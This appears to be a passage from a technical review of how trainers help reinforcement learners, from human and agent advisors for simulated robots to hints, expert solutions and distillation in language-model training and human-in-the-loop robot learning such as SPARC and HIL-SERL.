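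In a second experiment, Fachantidis and colleagues trained 30 teachers with identical settings, so that they differed only through chance and experience. The teachers' coefficient of variation had a correlation of −0.3 with their students' scores, which was statistically significant. The teachers' average score had a correlation of 0.3, which narrowly missed significance. A steady score was therefore about as good a predictor as a high one, and neither was a strong predictor. The two measures also overlap, since a higher average lowers the coefficient of variation. Both experiments are better evidence for checking how an agent teaches before relying on it than for any particular formula.

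### A person and a program with the same 100 suggestions

Moreira and colleagues compared human and artificial trainers using the simulated robot arm that sorts objects by colour and shape. Each trainer picked 100 consecutive actions before the main training. The artificial trainer was an agent that had already learned the task alone, with the same settings as the student. The human trainers were 11 volunteers aged 16 to 24. Most had little experience of artificial intelligence, and they were told beforehand how to solve the task.

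The robot had to put six objects on the correct tables. It received 0.4 for each of the first five and 1 for the last, so a perfect episode was worth 3, and a misplaced object ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over 300 episodes, the average totals were:

| Trainer | Total reward | Compared with no trainer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 369.9 | |
| People | 589.6 | +59% |
| Trained agent | 606.7 | +64% |

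The difference between people and the trained agent was not significant (p = 0.40). With only about ten students per method, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, so this doesn't prove that they were equally good. Moreira and colleagues attribute the agent's small lead to people needing time to understand the setup and react.

They also show three individual students with human trainers. A student whose trainer began with wrong advice collected 561, and one whose trainer gave almost perfect advice collected 630. The difference of 69 is four times the difference between the averages for people and for the trained agent. But chance also matters a lot, so this doesn't show that the choice of person matters more than the choice between a person and a program. The student without a trainer in the same comparison collected only 266, over 100 less than the average for its group.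 All the students behaved similarly by the end of training, whatever their trainer had done.

People did much better here than the judges in Mountain Car, partly because of the setup. They suggested actions instead of judging them, they had only four to choose from, and the robot waited until they decided. An episode takes at least 18 actions, so the training was over within about six episodes, before anyone had time to lose interest.

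### What an artificial trainer costs

Consulting a trained agent takes almost no effort, but someone has to train it first. In the robot arm experiment, the trainer had to learn the whole task without help, which is what advice is supposed to spare the student. If the trainer and student have the same states and actions, as they did in that experiment and in the cleaning task, the student could copy the trainer's network or table instead of being advised.

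Advice from a trained agent makes sense when the learner can't copy what the agent has learned. Fachantidis and colleagues give the example of a game that offers hints to a human player. The program can't transfer its action values to a person, but they share the same actions, so it can suggest "go left". Two robots that represent the world differently can also exchange advice when they can't copy each other's values. In many of the experiments with identical agents, the artificial trainer stands in for a person, and what matters is how well it does so.

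### Simulated people

A simulated user makes this substitution explicit. It is usually a program that has access to the right action and gives advice at a fixed rate and with fixed consistency. Bignold and colleagues could test 12 combinations of agent and simulated user in Mountain Car, with 100 runs of each, and change one property at a time. They could also limit the trainer's information, for example to the left slope of the valley. Doing the same with people would require a great many volunteers.

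It would also take superhuman patience. The agent without a memory needed 134,590 suggestions per run from the realistic trainer, which gave advice at 47 per cent of the steps. At half a second per step, a person would have to watch about 284,000 steps over 40 hours. The realistic judge gave feedback at 27 per cent of the steps and made 486,503 judgements, which would take about 250 hours at the same speed. Unlike the simulated trainers, which never stopped early, the students in the trial could leave whenever they wanted.

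Fixed probabilities also leave out where and when people make mistakes. The students' wrong suggestions were concentrated in the middle of the valley, but a simulated user is equally likely to be wrong everywhere. The students spoke up more often in states near the edges, which a car reaches only after it has learned to drive fairly well. The 2016 cleaning experiments were based on the opposite assumption, that people tire and say most at the beginning. The simulated judges also lack the bias towards praise that the trial had measured.

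The "pessimistic" judge is especially unlike a person. Bignold and colleagues set its accuracy at 24 per cent, half the realistic judge's 48. On yes-or-no judgements, carelessness alone wouldn't make a trainer wrong three times out of four. An agent that reversed this judge's advice would be right 76 per cent of the time, whereas the realistic judge's advice was too close to chance to be useful even when reversed. The agents had no way to detect this, and none of those with the pessimistic judge solved the task.

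An agent that stored the realistic judge's judgements learned faster than an agent without a trainer, although it received only 117 judgements and more than half were wrong. An agent without a memory received hundreds of thousands of equally unreliable judgements, which kept it from finding the best solution. Bignold and colleagues point out that the agent with the memory gradually stopped using the stored judgements, which explains why they did little lasting harm but not why they helped. Until someone explains the benefit, this result is a poor reason to trust human judgements that are no better than chance.

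### A language model as the trainer

A language model can take the trainer's place without having practised the task. A program describes the current state in words and lists the possible actions. The model picks one, and the program passes it to the agent as an instruction. The agent then learns as it would with any other trainer.

The cleaning robot takes about 60,000 steps in 3,000 episodes, so a trainer with an advice rate of 0.25 would have to answer roughly 15,000 questions. If the robot stored the answers, 53 would be enough, one for each state. It could phase out the stored advice on the same schedule as the agents with a memory. If each episode multiplies the chance of following that advice by 0.95, the chance falls below 10 per cent after 41 episodes.

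A model would probably make different mistakes from a tired person. If it relies on general knowledge about cleaning, it might suggest putting the sponge down on the table to free the robot's hand, which is sensible in a kitchen but ends the episode in this task with a reward of −1. It would probably make the same suggestion every time the robot came back to that state, so asking again wouldn't help. Judges who press the wrong key at random sometimes contradict themselves, which can reveal the error. A description that includes the rules of the task, or a filter against failed states, would be a better safeguard than asking the same model again.

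Its accuracy also has to be measured for each task, which takes many checks. If 90 out of 100 sampled answers are right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 per cent. In the unfiltered cleaning task, a trainer near the bottom of that range would hardly help, while one near the top would be almost as good as a perfect trainer.

### The trainers compared

The percentages for people in this table come from Mountain Car, and the entries for trained agents come from the cleaning task, so the rows are not a ranking.

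| Trainer | Accuracy | Availability | Coverage of states | Main cost | Typical bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who judges | 48% with half-second steps | 27% of steps | Any state the person can assess | Attention | Late judgements, too much praise |
| Person who suggests | 95% | 47% of steps | Any state where the person knows what to do | Attention | Late when the best action changes |
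| Specialist agent | High on its own route | Every step, if necessary | Mostly one route | A full training run | Guesses elsewhere |
| Evenly experienced agent | Good on both routes | Every step, if necessary | Nearly all states | A full training run | Less reward in its own training |
| Simulated user | The experimenter's choice | The experimenter's choice | The experimenter's choice | A solution to the task | No fatigue, no clustered errors |
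| Language model | Unknown until someone measures it | Every step, if necessary | Any state that a program can describe | A query for each new answer | Repeats the same mistake |

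## Hints and expert answers in the training of language models

A language model can be the learner as well as the trainer. When it practises on mathematics problems, a program can compare its final answer with the correct one, so people don't have to judge its work as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The state is the problem and the model's text so far. An action adds one token, a word or part of a word. The environment reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

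That reward may come only after thousands of tokens, so the model has the cleaning robot's problem on a larger scale. If it never produces a correct answer, it has nothing to learn from. A trainer can help by giving hints, partial or complete solutions, or a score for every token. Some of this help is used as a label, while the rest only steers what the model tries.

### Why a problem with no successes teaches nothing

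Many researchers train these models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

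If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. As *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) points out, the model can therefore improve on a problem where every attempt fails only indirectly, through what it learns from easier ones.

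Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, and a hint raises this to 30 per cent. (The rates are invented for the example.) With eight attempts, the formula gives:

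| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a group the model can learn from |
|---|---|
| 1% (no hint) | 8% |
| 30% (with the hint) | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

Without the hint, the model would need 284 attempts instead of eight to have a 94 per cent chance. Trainers can also give too much help. In the last row, a hint that almost gives away the answer produces as few useful groups as no hint.

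Models often fail every attempt at a training problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used training set, and it never found a correct answer to more than half of them.

### Expert solutions among the model's own attempts

One remedy is to put a correct solution into the group. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, do this with a method called LUFFY:

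1. The model writes seven attempts, and the training program adds one correct solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.
2. All eight get an advantage within the same group. LUFFY leaves out the division by the standard deviation.
3. The update makes the expert's tokens more likely, as if the model had written them itself.

If all seven attempts fail, the expert's solution has an advantage of 0.875. If three succeed, it has 0.5, and if all seven succeed, it has zero. The solution is therefore a label, but its weight shrinks as the model learns to solve the problem without it. Judah and colleagues also used the reward to set the weight on imitation, but with one weight for the whole task, while LUFFY has one for each problem.

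A plain version of the method learned fast and then levelled off, because it mainly reinforced expert tokens to which the model already gave a high probability. The update for a token with probability π is at most proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.01 for a token at 1 per cent and 0.25 for one at 50 per cent. LUFFY multiplies the update by 0.1/(π + 0.1)², which changes these values to 0.08 and 0.07. The model can then also learn steps it would otherwise almost never have written.

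The researchers compared LUFFY with several alternatives, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on example answers as labels. They used the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and during the tests it had no expert to help it:

| Training | Average on six mathematics tests | Average on three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
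| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Imitating the expert first and then learning from reward helped with mathematics but lowered scores on the other tests by more than 12 points, compared with reinforcement learning alone. LUFFY avoided that drop. It also trained a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on hard problems where rewards fell to zero under plain reinforcement learning.

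The expert's solutions can also be too different from what the learner would write. Xia and colleagues report that an even smaller Llama model averaged 14.7 on mathematics after training with LUFFY, down from 17.8 before any training. Qu and colleagues tried LUFFY with human-written solutions to their hard problems and could not make the training stable.

### Starting from a partial solution

Qu and colleagues use the human solutions differently. Their method, POPE, works like this:

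1. The researchers collect problems on which all of the model's 128 attempts failed.
2. For each problem, they look for the shortest opening of a human solution from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they take a random short one.
3. The model reads the problem and the opening, with an instruction to build on it, and writes the rest.
4. The update applies only to the text the model wrote.
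5. The model also practises each problem without the opening.

The opening decides where the model starts, and it never becomes a label. When the researchers turned the same solutions into labels, the results were far worse. These are success rates in per cent on problems without openings (AIME is an American mathematics competition):

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, at least one of 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
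|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with openings (POPE) | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on openings plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 |

The openings made a much bigger difference when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems. Success on the hard problems was 14.0 per cent with openings and 2.2 per cent without. The gap arose because plain reinforcement learning kept improving the model on problems it could already solve.

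Qu and colleagues think practice on problems with an opening helps on problems without one because the model often goes back over the opening as it reasons, and so passes through states it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the opening. It then did better on problems with openings and worse on problems without them. This fits the case for letting an agent gather its own experience, since help is more useful when it leads the agent through states the agent will meet again.

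Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, take the openings from the model's own rare successes, which they find by sampling until an attempt succeeds. Each hard problem appears once without an opening and three times with one, and the openings cover 40 to 80 per cent of a successful solution. This is a lot of advice, but the learning is still not supervised, because the update skips the opening and depends on the reward for what the model writes after it.

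Such starting points can save many attempts. Suppose a solution has 15 steps and the model gets each right a quarter of the time. It needs about a billion attempts on average for one success if it starts from the beginning, but only four if it starts one step from the end. If the model masters a step after one success and the starting point then moves back one step, it can learn the whole solution in about 60 attempts. Setlur and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind exists in the worst case. The openings count as guidance if they come from correct solutions the model could in principle learn to write, because Setlur and colleagues also proved that, under this condition, the best policy for the combined set of problems is still the best for the original ones.

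Models that practised only on problems with openings also got better at the same problems without them. The cleaning robot couldn't do this, because its table stores every state separately. The models also did more than copy the openings. On one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in almost 90 per cent of its answers to them. During training, the reward led it to use the theorem less and less and to turn more often to an approach that had appeared in under 2 per cent of its answers.

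The method raised a Llama model's success rate on AIME 2025 from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent. It reached the same training reward with half the computation of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even counting the computation needed to find the successful solutions.

### Hints for a model that is stuck

A hint can be much shorter than an opening, and the trainer can hold it back until the model needs it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, do both:

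1. For the first 15 per cent of training, the model gets no hints. Many problems that look too hard at the start turn out to be solvable with practice.
2. After that, when all attempts at a problem fail, the model gets a hint about the relevant concept. If it still fails, it gets a plan, and finally a concrete step of the calculation. Each hint arrives in pieces.
3. As soon as an attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the failed attempts in the group, and training continues as usual.

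Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9 on seven mathematics tests after this training, compared with 45.2 after plain GRPO and 46.6 after LUFFY. The training used hints for only 17.4 per cent of the samples. When Zhang and colleagues gave hints from the start, the average was about 9 per cent lower, which left little of the advantage over plain GRPO. When they went straight to the most concrete hints, the average was 48.4. They attribute the lower scores to the model coming to depend on hints. These results support restraint in giving hints, although more hints would not have turned the training into supervised learning.

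The size of the gain is uncertain. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, with 43.3 against 30.0, but that test has 30 problems and the model answered each once, so the difference is four problems. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, with other models and other training problems, Scaf-GRPO had no advantage:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, average on mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, average on mathematics |
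|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| LUFFY | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| HiLL, rewarding only mixed groups | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

HiLL is Xia and colleagues' own method. A second language model writes the hints after reading a failed attempt and a correct solution. It earns more reward if the hint leads to a mixture of successes and failures, and if the successes don't rely too heavily on the hint. The reliance of an attempt is

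log(probability of the attempt with the hint) − log(probability of the same attempt without it)

If R is the average reliance of the successful attempts, the success rates with and without the hint satisfy

rate without the hint ≥ rate with the hint × e^(−R)

In the example where a hint raises the success rate from 1 to 30 per cent, R must be at least log 30, or 3.4. A typical successful attempt is then at least 30 times as likely with the hint as without it. A hint to try factoring an expression usually has low reliance, because the model might have tried that without the hint, whereas a hint that writes out the factors has high reliance.

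Penalising reliance made the hints shorter and more about strategy, and added 0.9 and 1.5 points to the averages. However, each training step took 3.8 times as long as with plain GRPO for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for Qwen. All the methods trained for the same number of steps, so plain GRPO might have closed some of the gap with the extra time.

A hint can turn into a label if it is removed from the prompt before the update. Scaf-GRPO and HiLL keep the hint in the prompt, so the model learns to continue from it, and the skill then has to carry over to prompts without hints. *Beacon* (2026) removes the hint before the update but keeps the attempt it led to. The model then learns to give, without help, an answer it produced only with help, which is closer to imitation even though the model wrote every word. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch because it destabilised their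 training. *ADHint* (2025) describes another way imitation can arise. When attempts with and without hints are in the same group, those with hints can dominate, and the model starts copying the hint's style.

The most sceptical evidence comes from Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which compares 20 published reinforcement learning models with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing in time and from making fewer mistakes on problems that the original model could sometimes solve. Problems that only the trained model could solve, minus those that only the original could solve, added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang then trained a model on physics problems it almost never solved and supplied the missing physical set-up in five ways, including hints and a teacher's derivations. The help changed how the model behaved during training, but Yang couldn't show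 that it improved results on new problems more than plain reinforcement learning did. A hint that helps a model solve one training problem may therefore teach it little about others, although the experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit.

### A teacher that marks every token

On-policy distillation gives the learner far more help than any hint, without choosing a single action. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines it as follows:

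1. The student, the model in training, writes an attempt by itself.
2. At each position, the teacher, usually a stronger model, reads the student's text up to that point and works out its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In the cheapest version, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the most common, the teacher evaluates only the token that the student wrote. The token's mark is

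log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the mark is 0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the mark is −1.61, and the update makes the token less likely.

This method is close to DAgger, where the trainer labels the states that the learner reaches. The teacher scores every token the student writes but chooses none of them, and the student learns to agree with the teacher. An attempt of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 scores instead of one reward, even when every attempt at the problem fails. The method doesn't need a correct answer, so *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) could apply it to continuations of ordinary text.

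The trained student works without the teacher, but its goal during training was to match the teacher. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) therefore describes the teacher's ability as a ceiling for students that learn only in this way. The teacher's choices may also suit the teacher better than the student, a problem that Fachantidis and colleagues described in Pac-Man. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) addresses this by weighting the teacher's suggestions, which are still used as labels. Each suggestion is weighted by the reward the student can expect if it follows the suggestion and then continues alone, minus the reward it can expect if it chooses for itself.

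Another option is to train with the teacher first and the reward later, the order that *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) recommends in its title. If no stronger model is available, a model can be its own teacher. In the self-distillation methods that *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers, the model writes an attempt, and a copy of the model that is given a worked example or feedback then marks it.

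### Generalising and forgetting

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on labels and reinforcement learning (RL) from rewards lead to different abilities. The study trained models on an arithmetic card game and on finding a route through city streets, then changed the rules or the appearance of the tasks. In the card game, for example, the face cards might count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. According to the summary in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), SFT lowered performance on the changed tasks by 8 to 80 per cent, and RL raised it by 3 to 61 per cent.

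But the models that learned from reward had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, which they needed in order to produce answers in a stable format. The experiment therefore compared switching to rewards with continuing on labels, and doesn't show that rewards alone are enough.

*MEM1* (2025) found a similar contrast when tasks got longer. A model trained by reinforcement learning on two-question tasks scored 0.71 on those tasks and 1.90 on 16-question tasks. A supervised version scored 0.43 and zero, although it had also trained on tasks with one and three questions. The score probably counts correct answers, in which case 1.90 out of 16 is still poor.

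Later work attributes much of the failure to the particular labels used. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduced the failure and found that models could still follow altered instructions early in training but quickly lost this ability. The suspected cause is that every training example had the same prompt wording, so the models tied their answers to the wording instead of the rules. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that some of the earlier comparisons used short training runs or examples without long written reasoning.

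*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical model in which a problem can be solved by several methods. In this model, reinforcement learning generalises to any new mixture of methods, but supervised fine-tuning generalises only to mixtures of methods that were common enough in its examples. Labels fail for methods they don't cover well enough, much as perfect advice leaves gaps in the cleaning robot's table.

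A model can learn a new task well but forget old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning that reaches the same performance on the new task. They trace this difference to how far the model's answers to the new task move from its original ones. They measure this shift by the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers.

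A small example shows why the two kinds of training can differ. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A 49.5 per cent of the time, B 0.5 per cent, and wrong answers otherwise. If training only removes the wrong answers, the model gives A 99 per cent of the time and B 1 per cent, a divergence from the original model of log 2, or 0.69. If an expert labels every example B and the model learns this perfectly, it is just as accurate, but the divergence is log 200, or 5.3. Labels that followed the model's own preference for A would have caused as little change as the reward. The damage comes from labels the model would rarely produce, so supervised learning on the model's own correct answers should do less harm.

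The POPE results are similar. The model's success rate on AIME fell more after fine-tuning on full human solutions than after fine-tuning on short human openings that the model had completed.

### When a model needs examples first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes does. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success 0.08 per cent of the time, so it would take about 1,250 groups to get one useful one. If training on examples first raises the success rate to 5 per cent, about a third of the groups are useful. For such a model, a stage of pure imitation is the quickest way to make reinforcement learning possible.

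Examples can also be a better use of computation than reinforcement learning when a capable teacher exists. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without any examples. A smaller model trained on the large model's solutions matched or beat the same small model trained by long reinforcement learning. The researchers note that this only passes on what the large model had already discovered, and that some model still has to find the solutions by exploration.

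*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that examples before reinforcement learning help mainly when the original model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong. In *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), for example, models learned to solve visual puzzles quickly from reward alone, and a first stage of supervised fine-tuning made the later reinforcement learning less effective.

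The usual explanation is a loss of variety. Setlur and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on a small set of correct solutions, their model succeeded more often on a single attempt. But its answers soon became so alike that its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts fell during reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues found that a model trained with many passes over human solutions memorised them and stopped exploring, while after only a few passes it could no longer write reliably in its own style and hadn't yet learned the new one.

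The survey suggests stopping fine-tuning early, since early models make better starting points than models with the highest scores. It also reports that errors in training software had made the simple order, examples first and then rewards, look worse than it was. After researchers fixed the errors, the simple order beat several more elaborate mixtures. This is a reason to be careful with LUFFY's lead of only 1.9 points over the simple order on mathematics.

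A trainer can sometimes avoid labels by making the problem easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), for example, rewrites hard problems in simpler forms. But steering doesn't help if the model lacks a fact or technique that every solution needs. Qu and colleagues expect that the opening of a solution won't be enough for such problems, and that the model may have to learn from expert solutions as labels.

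## When the trainer should do more

The advice to keep a trainer's involvement low depends on three assumptions: the agent's mistakes do no serious harm, it has time to explore, and the environment reward is correct. All three hold for the simulated cleaning robot. Dropping a cup has no consequence beyond a reward of −1, the robot can practise for thousands of episodes, and it earns the full reward only when the table is clean. For physical robots, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

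### When a mistake costs too much

A robot that works with people can't try out actions on them at random. In *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues add that no simulator of human interaction is accurate enough to practise on, and that social situations have no clear reward.

Their method, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), gives a teacher the last word on every action. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a version that works like this:

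1. The robot picks the action with the highest value in its table and looks at the object or place involved.
2. The teacher has two seconds to choose a different action.
3. If the teacher does nothing, the robot goes ahead and the action earns a reward of 0.25. If the teacher chooses another action, the robot carries out that one instead, and it earns 0.5.
4. The robot updates the value of the action it carried out.

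The teacher never has to give a reward, because SPARC treats every action that the teacher chose or let pass as a good one.

Forty people, most with little knowledge of machine learning, used a rebuilt version of Sophie's kitchen to teach the robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Each had three sessions with SPARC and three with interactive reinforcement learning, in which they rewarded or punished Sophie and could point to objects. Half started with SPARC. Each session had up to 25 minutes of teaching and one test run without help. One researcher also taught the task five times with each method, as an expert.

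| | SPARC | Interactive reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time, first session | 9.0 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| Median teaching time, third session | 2.5 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Average workload rating | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| Expert's average teaching time | 0.6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Expert's average number of failures | 0 | 3.2 |

The first three rows cover the method each person used first. Sophie could bake the cake alone after 79 of the 120 SPARC sessions. With interactive reinforcement learning, only one participant in eight taught the task successfully. By their last SPARC session, more than half of the participants taught the whole task without a failure. Thirty-eight of the 40 participants preferred SPARC, often because it gave them control, although 10 found interactive reinforcement learning more natural.

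The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of control. Neither method passed rewards back from later steps to earlier ones, because Senft and colleagues wanted all the learning to come from the teacher. Without this, a reinforcement learner whose main reward comes at the end of the task loses most of its information. In Thomaz and Breazeal's original study, only one of 13 people failed to teach the task. Senft and colleagues attribute the difference in results to their participants' lack of experience with machine learning.

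### Whether SPARC is reinforcement learning

The update in SPARC looks much like Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The update takes the maximum over the actions in the current state s, whereas Q-learning would use the next state. The reward r is 0.25 or 0.5, regardless of what happens in the kitchen. If the teacher looks away while Sophie puts the eggs in the oven, the attempt fails, but the action still gets a reward of 0.25. Sophie then becomes more likely to repeat it, just as a supervised learner would if trained on a wrong label.

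Inattention can be expensive to undo. Suppose the table starts at zero and Sophie has the cleaning robot's learning rate and discount factor. A mistake that the teacher lets pass once has a value of 0.075, and a single correction gives the right action 0.17. If the teacher lets the mistake pass many times, its value approaches 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5. Sophie then needs seven corrections before she picks the right action herself. (These figures are this reference's own.)

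SPARC is therefore imitation in the form of reinforcement learning, and like TAMER it leaves the goal to the teacher. Senft and colleagues concede that one could argue the robot needs no learning algorithm, since it could reproduce the teacher's actions. They reply that the table removes loops from what the teacher showed and lets the robot continue from any state along the way. But a table that stored the latest label for each state would also do both.

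Imitation is a reasonable choice when there is no reward to learn from. In a later study, a teacher used SPARC to show a robot how to support children in an educational game. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues report in *From Evaluating to Teaching* that after 25 sessions, or about an hour and a half of teaching, the robot used its 655 possible actions in much the same proportions when acting alone as when supervised. The researchers wanted the robot to copy the teacher, and this result shows that it did.

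They also describe the drawbacks. The teacher needs an interface that shows what the robot is about to do early enough to stop it, and has to keep up with the robot without making too many mistakes. Some decisions, such as emergency braking in a car, can't wait for approval.

Blocking only dangerous actions, as the cleaning robot's filter does, wouldn't work with SPARC's implicit rewards. A supporter of sparse advice could argue that the trainer needs to do no more than this, which leaves the robot free to explore everything else. But a harmless detour that the trainer lets pass also earns 0.25, so the robot has to learn from the environment reward that the detour wastes time.

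### When the robot has only a few hours

Physical robots also have little time to explore. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, researchers at Berkeley published HIL-SERL, a system that lets a robot learn from reward while a person watches and takes over when necessary. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure in an earlier version:

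1. A person steers the robot through successes and failures. A classifier learns to recognise success from the camera images, and its verdict becomes the reward.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a separate memory.
3. The robot practises. The person can take over at any step with a 3D mouse, and the actions they take go into both the demonstration memory and the ordinary one.
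4. Each update uses equal amounts of data from the two memories and learns action values from the reward.

Although the person's actions make up an unusually large share of the data, this is reinforcement learning because the updates have no term for agreeing with the person.

People intervened often at first and less as the robot improved, until the intervention rate (the share of steps under human control) reached zero. They stopped because the robot no longer needed them, whereas the tiring trainer in the cleaning task gradually stopped on a fixed schedule.

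With reinforcement learning, the robots learned to insert computer memory, assemble a car dashboard and fit a timing belt, among other tasks. They succeeded in every test trial, and nearly all the tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training. Robots trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average. For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, in which a person also takes over when the robot goes wrong, but the person's actions become labels for the robot to copy. HG-DAgger had the same number of practice episodes as reinforcement learning and a similar amount of intervention. The robots trained by reinforcement learning also finished faster, in 5.4 seconds on average instead of 9.6, because discounting makes an early reward worth more.

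Three tasks show how much the human help mattered:

| Task | No human help | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | HIL-SERL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert computer memory | 0% | 48% | 100% | 29% |
| Assemble a dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% | 46% |

In the first two tasks, corrections during practice produced results that ten times the usual number of demonstrations could not. The pan task needed no corrections. The dashboard robot never succeeded without them, so keeping the trainer's involvement "as low as possible" would have been bad advice for that task.

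But Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that repeatedly carry the robot to success. These make it overestimate the value of its actions, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. In their experience, robots learned faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore.

### Results from 2026

Later work confirms that heavy early help can fade, but makes HIL-SERL look less dependable. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, a different team, compared their own method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five physical tasks. Each method started with the same 20 demonstrations. Afterwards, the robots succeeded this often without help:

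| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Plug into a power strip | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice. HIL-SERL did worse than imitation on every task, so people's corrections don't guarantee that reinforcement learning will be quick enough. However, the ReF-HIL team may have tuned HIL-SERL less well than its inventors would have.

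ReF-HIL keeps the robot close to actions that people have shown, but within that region it chooses actions only by their estimated reward. One version added a constant penalty for departing from a reference action learned from human successes. After about 70 minutes of training on the cable task, the robot with the penalty succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and still needed help at 11.3 per cent of steps. Without the penalty, it succeeded in 90 per cent and needed no help. Each version was trained only once, but the result fits the earlier two-action example, where rewarding agreement held the agent back.

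The trainer's help doesn't always decrease so quickly. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained robots that started from a large pretrained model. The intervention rate was 12.2 per cent for plugging in a phone charger and 17.0 per cent for hanging up a snack packet, but 65.3 per cent for aligning a piece of cloth. Success on the cloth task rose from 36.7 to 90.0 per cent. Their method keeps the robot close to people's corrections where these agree and gives it more freedom where they vary.

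A program can make some of the interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five physical tasks, with success 8.6 per cent higher. This saves people work, but the robot doesn't necessarily make more of its own choices, since the program may make them instead.

The corrections are often mediocre. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. People tended to step in when progress had stalled rather than after a single bad action, and their corrections were worse than their demonstrations. The robot's final policy often selected other actions, such as grasping an object from the opposite side.

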